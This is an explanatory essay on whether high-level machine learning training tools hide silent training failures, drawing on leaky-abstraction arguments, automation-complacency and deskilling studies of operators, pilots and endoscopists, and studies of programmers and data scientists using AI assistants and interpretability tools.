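# Do High-Level Machine Learning Tools Make Training Failures Harder to Notice?

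## What do training tools hide, and what is a silent failure?

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training sets from data. Practitioners usually start from libraries such as PyTorch, which supply the mathematical building blocks, and many add a higher-level tool that runs a whole training job from a single line of code. They can then train, reward and test a model while seeing very little of what the software does. Some practitioners worry that this makes mistakes harder to notice, especially those that never produce an error message. Their worry is a causal hypothesis that people would catch more mistakes if the tool hid less.

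### How a model learns, and how people test it

In supervised learning the model learns from examples that come with the right answers. PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, an introductory tutorial, uses 60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The program takes a batch of 64 pictures. In the forward pass, the network turns each picture into ten scores, one per class. A loss function compares the scores with the correct labels and returns a single number, the loss, which grows as the predictions get worse. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Finally an optimizer adjusts the parameters. The tutorial uses the simplest method:

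$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which is 0.001 in the tutorial. The program repeats the step with the next batch. The network classifies 43.1% of the test pictures correctly after one pass through the data and 70.3% after ten.

One easily forgotten line in that loop resets the gradients to zero. If a programmer leaves it out, PyTorch gives no error and adds each new gradient to the previous total, so every update includes gradients from all the earlier batches.

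Reinforcement learning replaces the labelled answers with a score. A common method for language models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Hugging Face, a company that maintains much of the open-source software for language models, explains it in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. The model writes several answers, called rollouts, to the same prompt. A reward function, which is a program or another model, gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The software converts the rewards into advantages by comparing each answer with the rest of its group:

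$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem, and the two correct ones earn 1 while the two wrong ones earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The update then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Developers can add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from a reference model. Training strengthens whatever behaviour the reward function scores highly, even if the developer didn't intend to reward it.

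An evaluation measures a model's performance without changing its parameters. For the clothing pictures, the software counts correct labels. Evaluating a language model takes more steps, because the software must build a prompt from each test question, send it to the model, extract an answer from the reply and score it. A program that does this is called an evaluation harness.

### The same job as a loop and as one call

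Hugging Face's course on language models teaches one training job twice. The job is to take BERT, a small language model that already exists, and train it further to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The long version, in Hugging Face's *A full training loop*, comes down to about ten operations:

1. Put the model into training mode.
2. Take the next batch of sentence pairs.
3. Move the batch to the graphics processor.
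4. Run the model on it.
5. Read off the loss.
6. Compute the gradients.
7. Have the optimizer change the parameters.
8. Lower the learning rate by one notch.
9. Reset the gradients to zero.
10. Advance the progress bar and return to operation 2.

Before the loop, the programmer also has to delete unused data columns, rename another column, and create the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. After the loop, the programmer has to write a separate loop for evaluation.

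The short version, in Hugging Face's *Fine-tuning a model with the Trainer API*, hands the model and the data to an object called a Trainer and then calls `trainer.train()`. The only setting that the user must supply is a folder for the results. The reference documentation, Hugging Face's *Trainer*, lists more than 100 settings, all with default values, and so a user who accepts the defaults has made decisions like these without necessarily knowing it:

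| Decision | Default |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 8 examples per device |
| Length of training | Three passes through the data |
| Learning rate | Starts at 0.00005 and falls in a straight line |
| Very large gradients | Scaled down when their overall size exceeds 1.0 ("gradient clipping") |
| Data columns the model does not accept | Removed |
| Order of examples | Random, from a fixed seed |
| Progress reports | Training loss every 500 steps |
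| Evaluation during training | None |

The last row means a user can finish a run without any measure of how well the model performs, which the course states openly.

Hugging Face presents the explicit loop as replicating the Trainer by hand, but the loop omits gradient clipping, which the Trainer applies by default. The course mentions clipping only as an optional improvement. The explicit loop reaches 84.3% accuracy and the Trainer 85.8%, a gap of six sentence pairs out of 408. Random variation between runs could easily produce a gap of that size, so nobody could tell from the two scores that the procedures differed.

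The explicit loop also hides some of the computation, so the two versions differ only in how much they hide. The model object computes the loss internally, which keeps the loss formula out of the loop, and a single line computes the gradient for every parameter.

The GRPO tool for reinforcement learning needs only a model name, a reward function and a dataset. By default, it sets the weight of the KL penalty to zero because, according to Hugging Face, several recent studies found the penalty unnecessary for this method. The software logs the model's distance from the reference model only when that weight is above zero, so a user who keeps the default also loses that measurement. For evaluation, lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points* documents a function that takes a model and a list of tasks and returns scores. The function does not apply a chat template, the set of markers that a chat model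 expects around a user's message, unless the user asks for it.

### Leaky abstractions and silent failures

An abstraction is an interface that lets someone use a system without seeing or specifying how it works inside. The Trainer and PyTorch are both abstractions. An abstraction is leaky when users must understand the hidden details to get correct results.

In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky argues that every non-trivial abstraction leaks to some degree, meaning that the details it hides can still affect the user. His main example is TCP, the protocol that delivers email and web pages. The network underneath can lose or reorder messages, so TCP checks what arrived and resends what is missing. Users can usually ignore that network, but everything slows down when it is overloaded, and nothing arrives when a cable is cut.

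Users sometimes need to know how the Trainer works internally to change one part of it correctly, and Hugging Face documents such cases. For example, someone who replaces the loss calculation may also have to change an internal flag. Otherwise, Hugging Face warns, the loss can be slightly inaccurate under gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several small batches before one update.

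In a 2016 post, *Yes you should understand backprop*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied Spolsky's term to backpropagation, the procedure that computes a neural network's gradients. Karpathy (2019) extended the claim to training as a whole in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*. He complained of libraries that advertise 30-line examples and give the false impression that training is "plug and play", and argued that people who use the technology without understanding it are likely to fail. He also argued that neural network training fails silently, because a misconfigured network will raise an error "only if you're lucky" and most of the time will train but work a bit worse.

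A silent failure is a fault that changes what the model learns or what a test measures without stopping the program or producing an error message. Karpathy's two claims are often made together, but they are separate. His examples of silent failure include an off-by-one error that gives the model the answer it should predict, and an attempt to clip the gradients that clips the loss instead. Both are mistakes in hand-written code. A person using the Trainer could hardly make the clipping mistake, since the tool does the clipping.

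### Why a training program keeps running

A mistake in ordinary code often stops the program because it breaks a rule that the language or library checks. For example, the code might pass a number to a function that needs text, or look up a key that does not exist. Neural network layers enforce much weaker rules. They accept any array of numbers with the right shape, and numbers with the wrong meaning usually have the right shape too.

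Training then hides part of the damage. The optimizer lowers whatever loss the code computes, and it will find parameters that work around a fault if such parameters exist. In one example from Karpathy's post, a program mirrors some training pictures from left to right to add variety, but does not mirror the labels. The network can learn to recognise mirrored pictures and flip its predictions for them, so it still performs well. In another, the code confuses the dimension that separates one picture from the next, so each prediction draws on other pictures in the batch. The network mostly learns to ignore them. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), a tool that runs quick checks on PyTorch models, found a fault of this kind in published code. Predictions from GCViT, an image model in the timm library, depended on which other images were in the batch.

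Another difficulty is that nobody knows the correct output in advance. Software testers call a rule that separates right results from wrong ones an oracle. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, sorted silent bugs into nine kinds and concluded that eight lack a general oracle. The exception is a wrong gradient, which a tester can compare with a numerical estimate. A few other values can also be checked, such as the loss before training, but no similar calculation gives the right loss for step 5,000. A network that has learned nothing should give each of ten classes a probability of about one tenth, which makes the loss about $-\ln(1/10)$, or 2.303. The first loss that the PyTorch tutorial prints is 2.298.

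### Three routes to harm, and a rival explanation

If hiding does harm, it could do so in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Concealment means that the tool does not show a detail. For example, when a loss is infinite or "not a number" (the result of invalid arithmetic), the Trainer by default logs the average of recent valid losses instead. This changes only the log, not the gradients. Someone watching the log for signs of trouble would therefore see an ordinary number when the calculation had broken down.

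Inattention means the tool shows a detail and the user does not check it. The evaluation harness prints a warning if the user applies no chat template to a model whose name or settings contain "inst" or "chat", but it still runs the test. It also saves every answer the model gave, which helps only if somebody reads them. (A chat model with neither string in its name or settings triggers no warning, so in that case the tool conceals the fault.) Routine warnings add to the problem. Loading BERT for the sentence-pair task produces a message that some parameters have random values, and the course rightly tells learners to expect it. A user who is used to skipping that message may also skip it when it lists parameters that should have loaded.

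Skill loss means that the user checks the detail but doesn't understand it, because they have forgotten what they knew or never learned it. Spolsky made this point when he wrote that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". He argued that a programmer who has only ever used the abstraction gets stuck whenever it leaks.

The rival explanation is that training is hard to check at any level of abstraction, whether or not people use high-level tools. Silent faults do occur far below the Trainer. *TTrace (2025)* tested Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, libraries that split the training of large models across many processors. It reproduced 11 known silent bugs and found three new ones in the latest stable releases, all of which NVIDIA confirmed. Zhang and colleagues found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, 74% of which had persisted for more than three years. *Demystifying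 the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) cites separate studies of silent bugs in users' programs and in libraries, and studies those in compilers, which translate a model into fast machine instructions. Reading all the code might not be enough to find a fault. *Deep4ge* (2026), a collection of 14,227 training runs with known faults, assumes that debugging requires watching how a run develops over time.

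This evidence makes the rival explanation plausible but doesn't establish it. Lists of bugs include only those somebody eventually found, and they don't show how often people at each level miss bugs. *TTrace* supposes that engineers fix most silent bugs during development, which, if true, would favour working directly with low-level code. A PyTorch bug that lasts three years fits both explanations, because the maintainers missed it even though they could read the faulty code, while an abstraction hid it from the many people who only call PyTorch.

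### What evidence would tell them apart

The most direct test would be to randomly assign practitioners to the explicit loop or the single call, plant the same faults in both, and count how many each group catches. If training is simply hard to check, both groups should do about equally badly. If the single-call group does worse, variations on the experiment could show why. Displaying the hidden value should close the gap if the cause is concealment. If the cause is inattention, displaying the value will do little, and pausing the run until the user confirms it should do more. Neither measure helps much with skill loss, because the user confirms the value without recognizing that it is wrong. A short experiment would probably miss skill loss, since skills fade or fail to form over months, so researchers would also have to compare people who learned on different tools.

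Detection rates alone don't show which tool is safer, because the tools also change how many mistakes people make. If people make $N$ mistakes and catch a share $d$ of them, $N(1-d)$ remain. Suppose, for illustration, that people who write the training loop themselves make ten mistakes and catch six, while people who use a single call make three and catch one. The second group catches a smaller share, 33% against 60%, but is left with two uncaught mistakes, while the first has four. In this case the high-level tool would be the safer choice even though it made mistakes harder to notice.

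No published experiment appears to have varied how high-level a training tool is and measured which failures people noticed. The tools' documentation establishes only the first step in the argument, that the tools make consequential decisions out of the user's sight. Researchers have long studied whether people become worse at noticing faults when software takes over a task, but in other settings, such as cockpits and control rooms.

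## Does automation make its operators less vigilant and less skilled?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating most of a job might make people worse at the part that remains. She had in mind industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by for trouble. Designers may automate because they consider operators unreliable, she wrote, yet they leave operators the tasks that they, as designers, could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators still have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice they need to do both.

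### Bainbridge's argument

Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how far and how fast to move a control. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may therefore control it like a beginner. The operator also takes over when the process is already going wrong and takes more skill than usual to control.

Operators need to know the plant to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge thought people build this knowledge by using it and seeing whether it works, and that they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. On manual plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to find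 this out, but someone who has to step in suddenly must act without that knowledge.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but somebody has to notice when it stops working. They can also make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

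She saw a more serious problem, which is that the operator can't follow the computer's decisions as it makes them. The computer has the job because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster and more exactly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. People training neural networks are in much the same position, since nobody checks millions of gradients by eye and they look at the loss curve instead.

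Automation can also mask a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe slowly blocks, the controller opens a valve further to keep the flow steady, so the flow reading stays normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge called this camouflage and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An optimizer can similarly mask a bug by finding parameters that compensate for mirrored images whose labels were not mirrored.

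Bainbridge also gave some reasons to doubt that automation makes operators less vigilant or less skilled. She wrote that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use to control the process, but may be as poor as operators of automated systems at noticing changes in the others. By the same reasoning, a programmer who writes the training loop by hand would get to know the learning-rate schedule and the gradient reset, but might still overlook test examples in the training data. Bainbridge also cited simulator studies in which automation helped. In one, pilots reported planning in more depth during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it left them free to think.

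### Watching a system that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people stop checking automation that behaves consistently. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of the same design in more detail. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while an automatic routine monitored four gauges. A pointer drifted from its normal position sixteen times every ten minutes, and the routine corrected most of these faults. Participants knew that the routine was imperfect and had to catch the remaining faults by pressing a key within ten seconds.

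For one group, the routine's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of 16 faults for some members and 9 of 16 for the others. For the second group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups had detected faults at similar, high rates when they monitored by hand.

People whose routine varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose routine had constant reliability kept catching few of them, and the gap was statistically significant in every ten-minute block after the first. How reliable the routine was made no significant difference, and people whose routine missed seven faults every ten minutes did about as badly as people whose routine missed two. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

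In the 1993 paper's two experiments, which covered 40 people, participants caught faults very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, however the routine performed. They became complacent only when other work competed for their attention. That condition probably applies to most people with a training run in progress, since they do something else while it runs.

All four gauges stayed on the screen throughout. The missed faults therefore show inattention, and the experiment does not test concealment.

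### Taking over after a failure

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from coded rules, and then had it fail so that people had to take over. After the failure, people made slower decisions when they had low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, as people received answers instead of working them out. If they are right, users who are shown a default learning rate may be less aware of what is happening in training than users who have to choose one.

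Airline pilots make a useful test of skill loss because they once learned to do by hand what the automation now does. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots into a full flight simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots had about 17,800 flying hours each on average. Their hand-eye skills had mostly survived, even though only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director shows a pilot which control movements to make.)

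The pilots did worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Without the computer that normally keeps track of the route, four of the 16 failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot must abandon the landing if the runway is not in sight, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors that Casner and colleagues recorded.

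The experimenters also made instruments fail, having secretly disabled the system that announces such failures.

| Failure | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 |

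Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, and 15 followed the false airspeed until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such failures in their airline's training did no better than the others. Someone training a model might similarly see that a loss curve looks odd without being able to tell which of a hundred settings to suspect.

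About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots' mental skills fade unless they keep following what the automation is doing. But the correlations come from only 16 people, and a distractible pilot might navigate badly with or without years of automation. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown less automated aircraft. Its reassuring finding about fine-motor flying skills is disputed too. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, concluded that automation erodes those skills as well.

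### What the experiments show together

Experiments on this subject have often conflicted. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 of them. The lumberjack effect, named for the notion that taller trees fall harder, is the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails.

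A task can be divided into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software at these stages might flag a symptom, make a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run an infusion pump. The degree of automation rises when software takes on later stages, or when it does more within a stage, for instance by going from offering a list of options to acting unless a person objects.

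Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. It ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, then measured how well the two orders agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

| Outcome | Experiments that measured it | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
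| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack idea predicts, though the individual experiments varied a good deal. More automation made performance after a failure worse in five of the nine experiments that measured it.

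The losses seemed to begin when software went from analysing information to choosing the action. Six experiments compared systems on either side of that boundary, but only two measured performance after a failure. In those two, the average tau between degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, close to a perfect inverse relationship, but two experiments are thin evidence for such a strong correlation. If the boundary is real, `trainer.train()` is well beyond it, since the Trainer supplies a learning rate by default and carries out every update. A tool that only plots the gradients and flags unusual ones would stay on the safer side.

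### The objection from complex workplaces

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results predict much outside the laboratory. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students, and in those four the pattern mostly disappears. While the automation worked, performance rose with the degree of automation in one experiment, fell in another and did not change in the other two. Only one of the four measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

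Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator with different amounts of automation. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the computer support never failed. The fault was a plant valve that would not close, and a system built to help crews run procedures might well help them deal with it. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether crews knew which readings were important, rather than whether they knew the current readings. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more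 automation left them further out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for real workplaces.

The argument over the valve also applies to training tools. If the Trainer miscalculates a loss, the automation has failed, as it did in the experiments behind the meta-analysis. But if the Trainer works perfectly on data that contain the test answers, the fault is in the user's data, much as the fault in the nuclear study was in the valve rather than the software. More automation did not make those crews worse at dealing with the valve. That study had few crews and involved a different job, so it is limited evidence about training tools, but it is a reason not to assume that the lumberjack effect extends to data leakage.

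### Endoscopists after the introduction of AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary practice at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from about three months before the software was introduced and three months after. The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

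The later group of patients was slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, and included more men, which would tend to raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The Hospitalist reported that the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. But the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked during the same months without exposure to AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

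Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to on-screen prompts and searched less carefully on the days without them. Such inattention might reverse quickly.

A longer study found no such decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, discusses work by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, where detection without AI kept improving over three years, particularly among the best performers. In the same data, examinations without AI found more of the larger adenomas and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter's explanation is that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones.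 This may be right, but the study was observational, so the patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. If so many alerts do distract doctors, even accurate ones can draw attention away from other things, and a training tool that prints many minor warnings might do the same.

### Automating a task and hiding how it works

Training tools usually automate a task, doing it in place of a person, and also hide how it is done. Either can happen without the other, so the automation studies are not necessarily evidence about abstraction. An experimenter could cover a dial without automating anything, and a Trainer that printed every dropped column, clipped gradient and change of learning rate would automate as much as the current one while hiding far less.

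In the strongest results above, the automation hid little of what people needed to see. The Polish endoscopists could see the whole video with or without AI, and the participants who missed drifting gauges could look at them at any time, so concealment cannot explain either result. If training tools have the same effect, showing users more of what the tools are doing might not remove it.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of what people can see. All three used licensed crews in a nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, displays showed what small automatic devices such as controllers and interlocks were doing, and the crews performed better. In the third, software carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear.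 The Trainer is more like the software in the third experiment, because it runs a procedure from start to finish.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* found that showing participants more about an automated aid made no significant difference in a fast-changing decision task. When the experimenters took the aid away, participants showed little sign of having learned to do the task themselves. Other research is more favourable to openness. For example, *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis in which showing people more about the automation made them more accurate but also more dependent on it.

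### What carries over to model training

Of the three routes to harm, inattention has the best support, because experimenters produced it at will, at least in people with other work to do. The evidence for skill loss is weaker because it comes from studies of pilots that had no comparison group and from doctors who may have searched less carefully rather than lost skill. These studies hardly test concealment, apart from the few that varied the displays.

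A pilot with a false airspeed reading has seconds or minutes to respond, while a training run can last for days, and its owner can pause it, plot something else or ask a colleague. Bainbridge concluded that people "can be impressive problem solvers" when they are not under time pressure. The slower decisions that Endsley and Kiris observed would do little harm here. People also don't need to watch a loss curve for hours, so the half-hour limit on vigilance matters less than whether they look at all, and whether they look at the right thing.

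A longer run also gives a fault more time to do damage, and the fault may never be detected. In the simulator, a pilot who followed the wrong instrument soon heard an alert, and in the gauge experiment each missed fault ended after ten seconds. A silent training failure triggers no such alert. The pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong, but the failures they faced produced puzzling readings, whereas a faulty training run can produce readings that look normal.

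Control-room operators seldom choose their automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Someone training a model can usually switch to manual control whenever they like by replacing the Trainer with an explicit loop, and some who chose the Trainer could have written the loop themselves. Because people choose their tools, field evidence is also harder to interpret. If beginners prefer high-level tools, the users of those tools will know less on average, even if using them has not given anyone false beliefs or weakened their skills.

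The largest gap in this evidence concerns people who never learned to do the task by hand. All 16 of Casner's pilots had practised navigating by hand during their training, and the Polish endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so both studies tested whether an existing skill fades. Many people who train models started with a high-level library. They are more like the later operators Bainbridge worried about, who had no earlier skill to rely on. Studies of programmers, including a randomized trial of programmers using AI, are closer to their situation.

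## Do people who work through high-level tools and coding agents understand less?

Programmers often have to learn an unfamiliar library on the job, and many now do it with an AI assistant that can write the code for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial to see whether programmers learn less that way. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a website.

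All participants had instructions and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete and correct solution if asked. All participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. The first had to print a message every second while other functions ran, and the second had to fetch records and handle missing ones. Everyone then took a quiz on concepts, reading code and debugging, without AI.

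The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. Either gap is large for half an hour's work, and one that size would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if the assistant had no effect. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. All 26 people in the AI group completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

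The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. If the pattern holds up, it is worrying for anyone who has to work out why a training run has gone wrong.

### Learning from error messages

The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the task, and the typical AI user ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the extra errors helped the first group learn. In Python, calling an asynchronous function only creates an object, which the program must then "await" to run the function. Programmers who forget this step get a warning that the function was never awaited, and those who pass Trio the object where it expects a function get a type error. To fix either problem, participants had to work out how Trio runs functions, which the quiz tested.

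This explanation is plausible, but it applies poorly to silent failures. Someone who writes a training loop by hand will learn about array shapes from error messages, but will get no message after forgetting to reset the gradients. Writing low-level code may therefore teach people least about the faults that are hardest to notice, unless they also compare their results with something they trust.

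### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it for all the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
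| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the average score is about 33% for the first three groups and about 69% for the last three, which is slightly better than people without AI scored. On these numbers, the whole shortfall comes from the half of the AI users who left the thinking to the assistant. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more capable or curious ones may have chosen to ask about concepts. The groups are also very small. For both reasons, Anthropic does not claim that the style of use caused the scores.

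Participants who retyped the assistant's code by hand did about as well on the quiz as those who pasted it. Beginners who write out the training loop before they use the Trainer will therefore probably learn little if they copy it from a course without asking what each line is for.

The trial took about an hour, covered one library, Trio, and tested people straight afterwards. It can't show whether the AI users would catch up after a few weeks of using Trio, or whether the others would remember what they had learned. Participants received a flat fee, and nobody's job depended on knowing the library. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which write and run code with little human involvement, to reduce learning further, but they did not test any.

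The trial is evidence for a form of skill loss that the studies of pilots and endoscopists could not test, in which people never acquire the skill. It is not evidence about the effects of hiding code, because the AI assistant, unlike a high-level library, put its code on participants' screens, where they could have read every line.

### Data scientists with a tool for looking inside models

If people miss faults mainly because they cannot see them, a tool that shows how a model works should help a great deal. Interpretability tools are built to do this by plotting how much each input, such as a person's age or occupation, contributed to a model's prediction.

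In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each use an interpretability tool that the researchers had set up. Each participant also received a dataset from the 1994 US census and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The exercise contained six problems of a kind data scientists had described in earlier interviews.

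| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 |
| The same information about education included twice | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

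On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Most recognized the last two, which call for general caution, but they noticed the four faults in the data in only 11 of 44 attempts. The marking was generous, since the researchers asked a question aimed at each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

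The fault with the ages shows that a person can miss a problem even when the tool displays it and they examine the output. Kaur and colleagues had changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000. The model therefore learned that 38-year-olds are unusually well paid, and the plot showed a sharp spike at that age. One participant noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Other participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

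Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. For about half the respondents, the researchers rearranged the labels so that the inputs that mattered least appeared to matter most. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely than the others to voice a suspicion about it, and they rated it just as ready for use. No more than 6% of respondents could accurately explain what the score on any of the plots meant.

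The survey also randomly assigned people to one of two tools, one of the few experiments in this area to compare designs. One tool plotted the parts of a model that was simple enough to show directly. The other used a more complex model and calculated afterwards how much each input contributed to its predictions. People read the first tool's plots more accurately and with less mental effort, but they were not noticeably more likely to say that something looked wrong.

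Experience did seem to help, since respondents who had worked with machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But neither part of the study included a group without an interpretability tool, so we can't tell from it whether the tools made people better or worse at finding faults. At most, the study establishes that displaying the relevant detail is often not enough for people to find a fault.

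### Automated machine learning

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, automates more than the Trainer does. The user supplies a table of data and says which column to predict, and the software prepares the inputs, tries many types of model, tunes them and returns the best. Researchers have studied AutoML users several times, though mostly to learn whether they trust it and how it fits into their work.

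*Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020) showed 20 students with machine learning experience screenshots from a commercial AutoML product that had built models for approving loans. Every student saw a basic version and a version with one addition, either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the software had created new inputs. Three students said they would put one of the models into use when shown the basic version, compared with 16 when shown the version with the addition. Average trust was also higher with the addition, at 4.1 on a five-point scale compared with 3.2.

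The experiment had no planted faults, so it does not show whether the extra trust was deserved. A chart of the data could give a careful reader good reason to trust or distrust a model. But a diagram of the process gives very little evidence of whether the process worked, and nine of the ten students who saw that diagram would have used a model. A tool that shows more of its workings could make people check less if the display increases their trust more than it helps them judge the model.

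Drozdal and colleagues also had the students rank 27 pieces of information by their importance for trust. Measures of the model's performance ranked first, while how the software had split the data between training and testing ranked 24th. This order is unfortunate because a bad split can inflate the performance measures.

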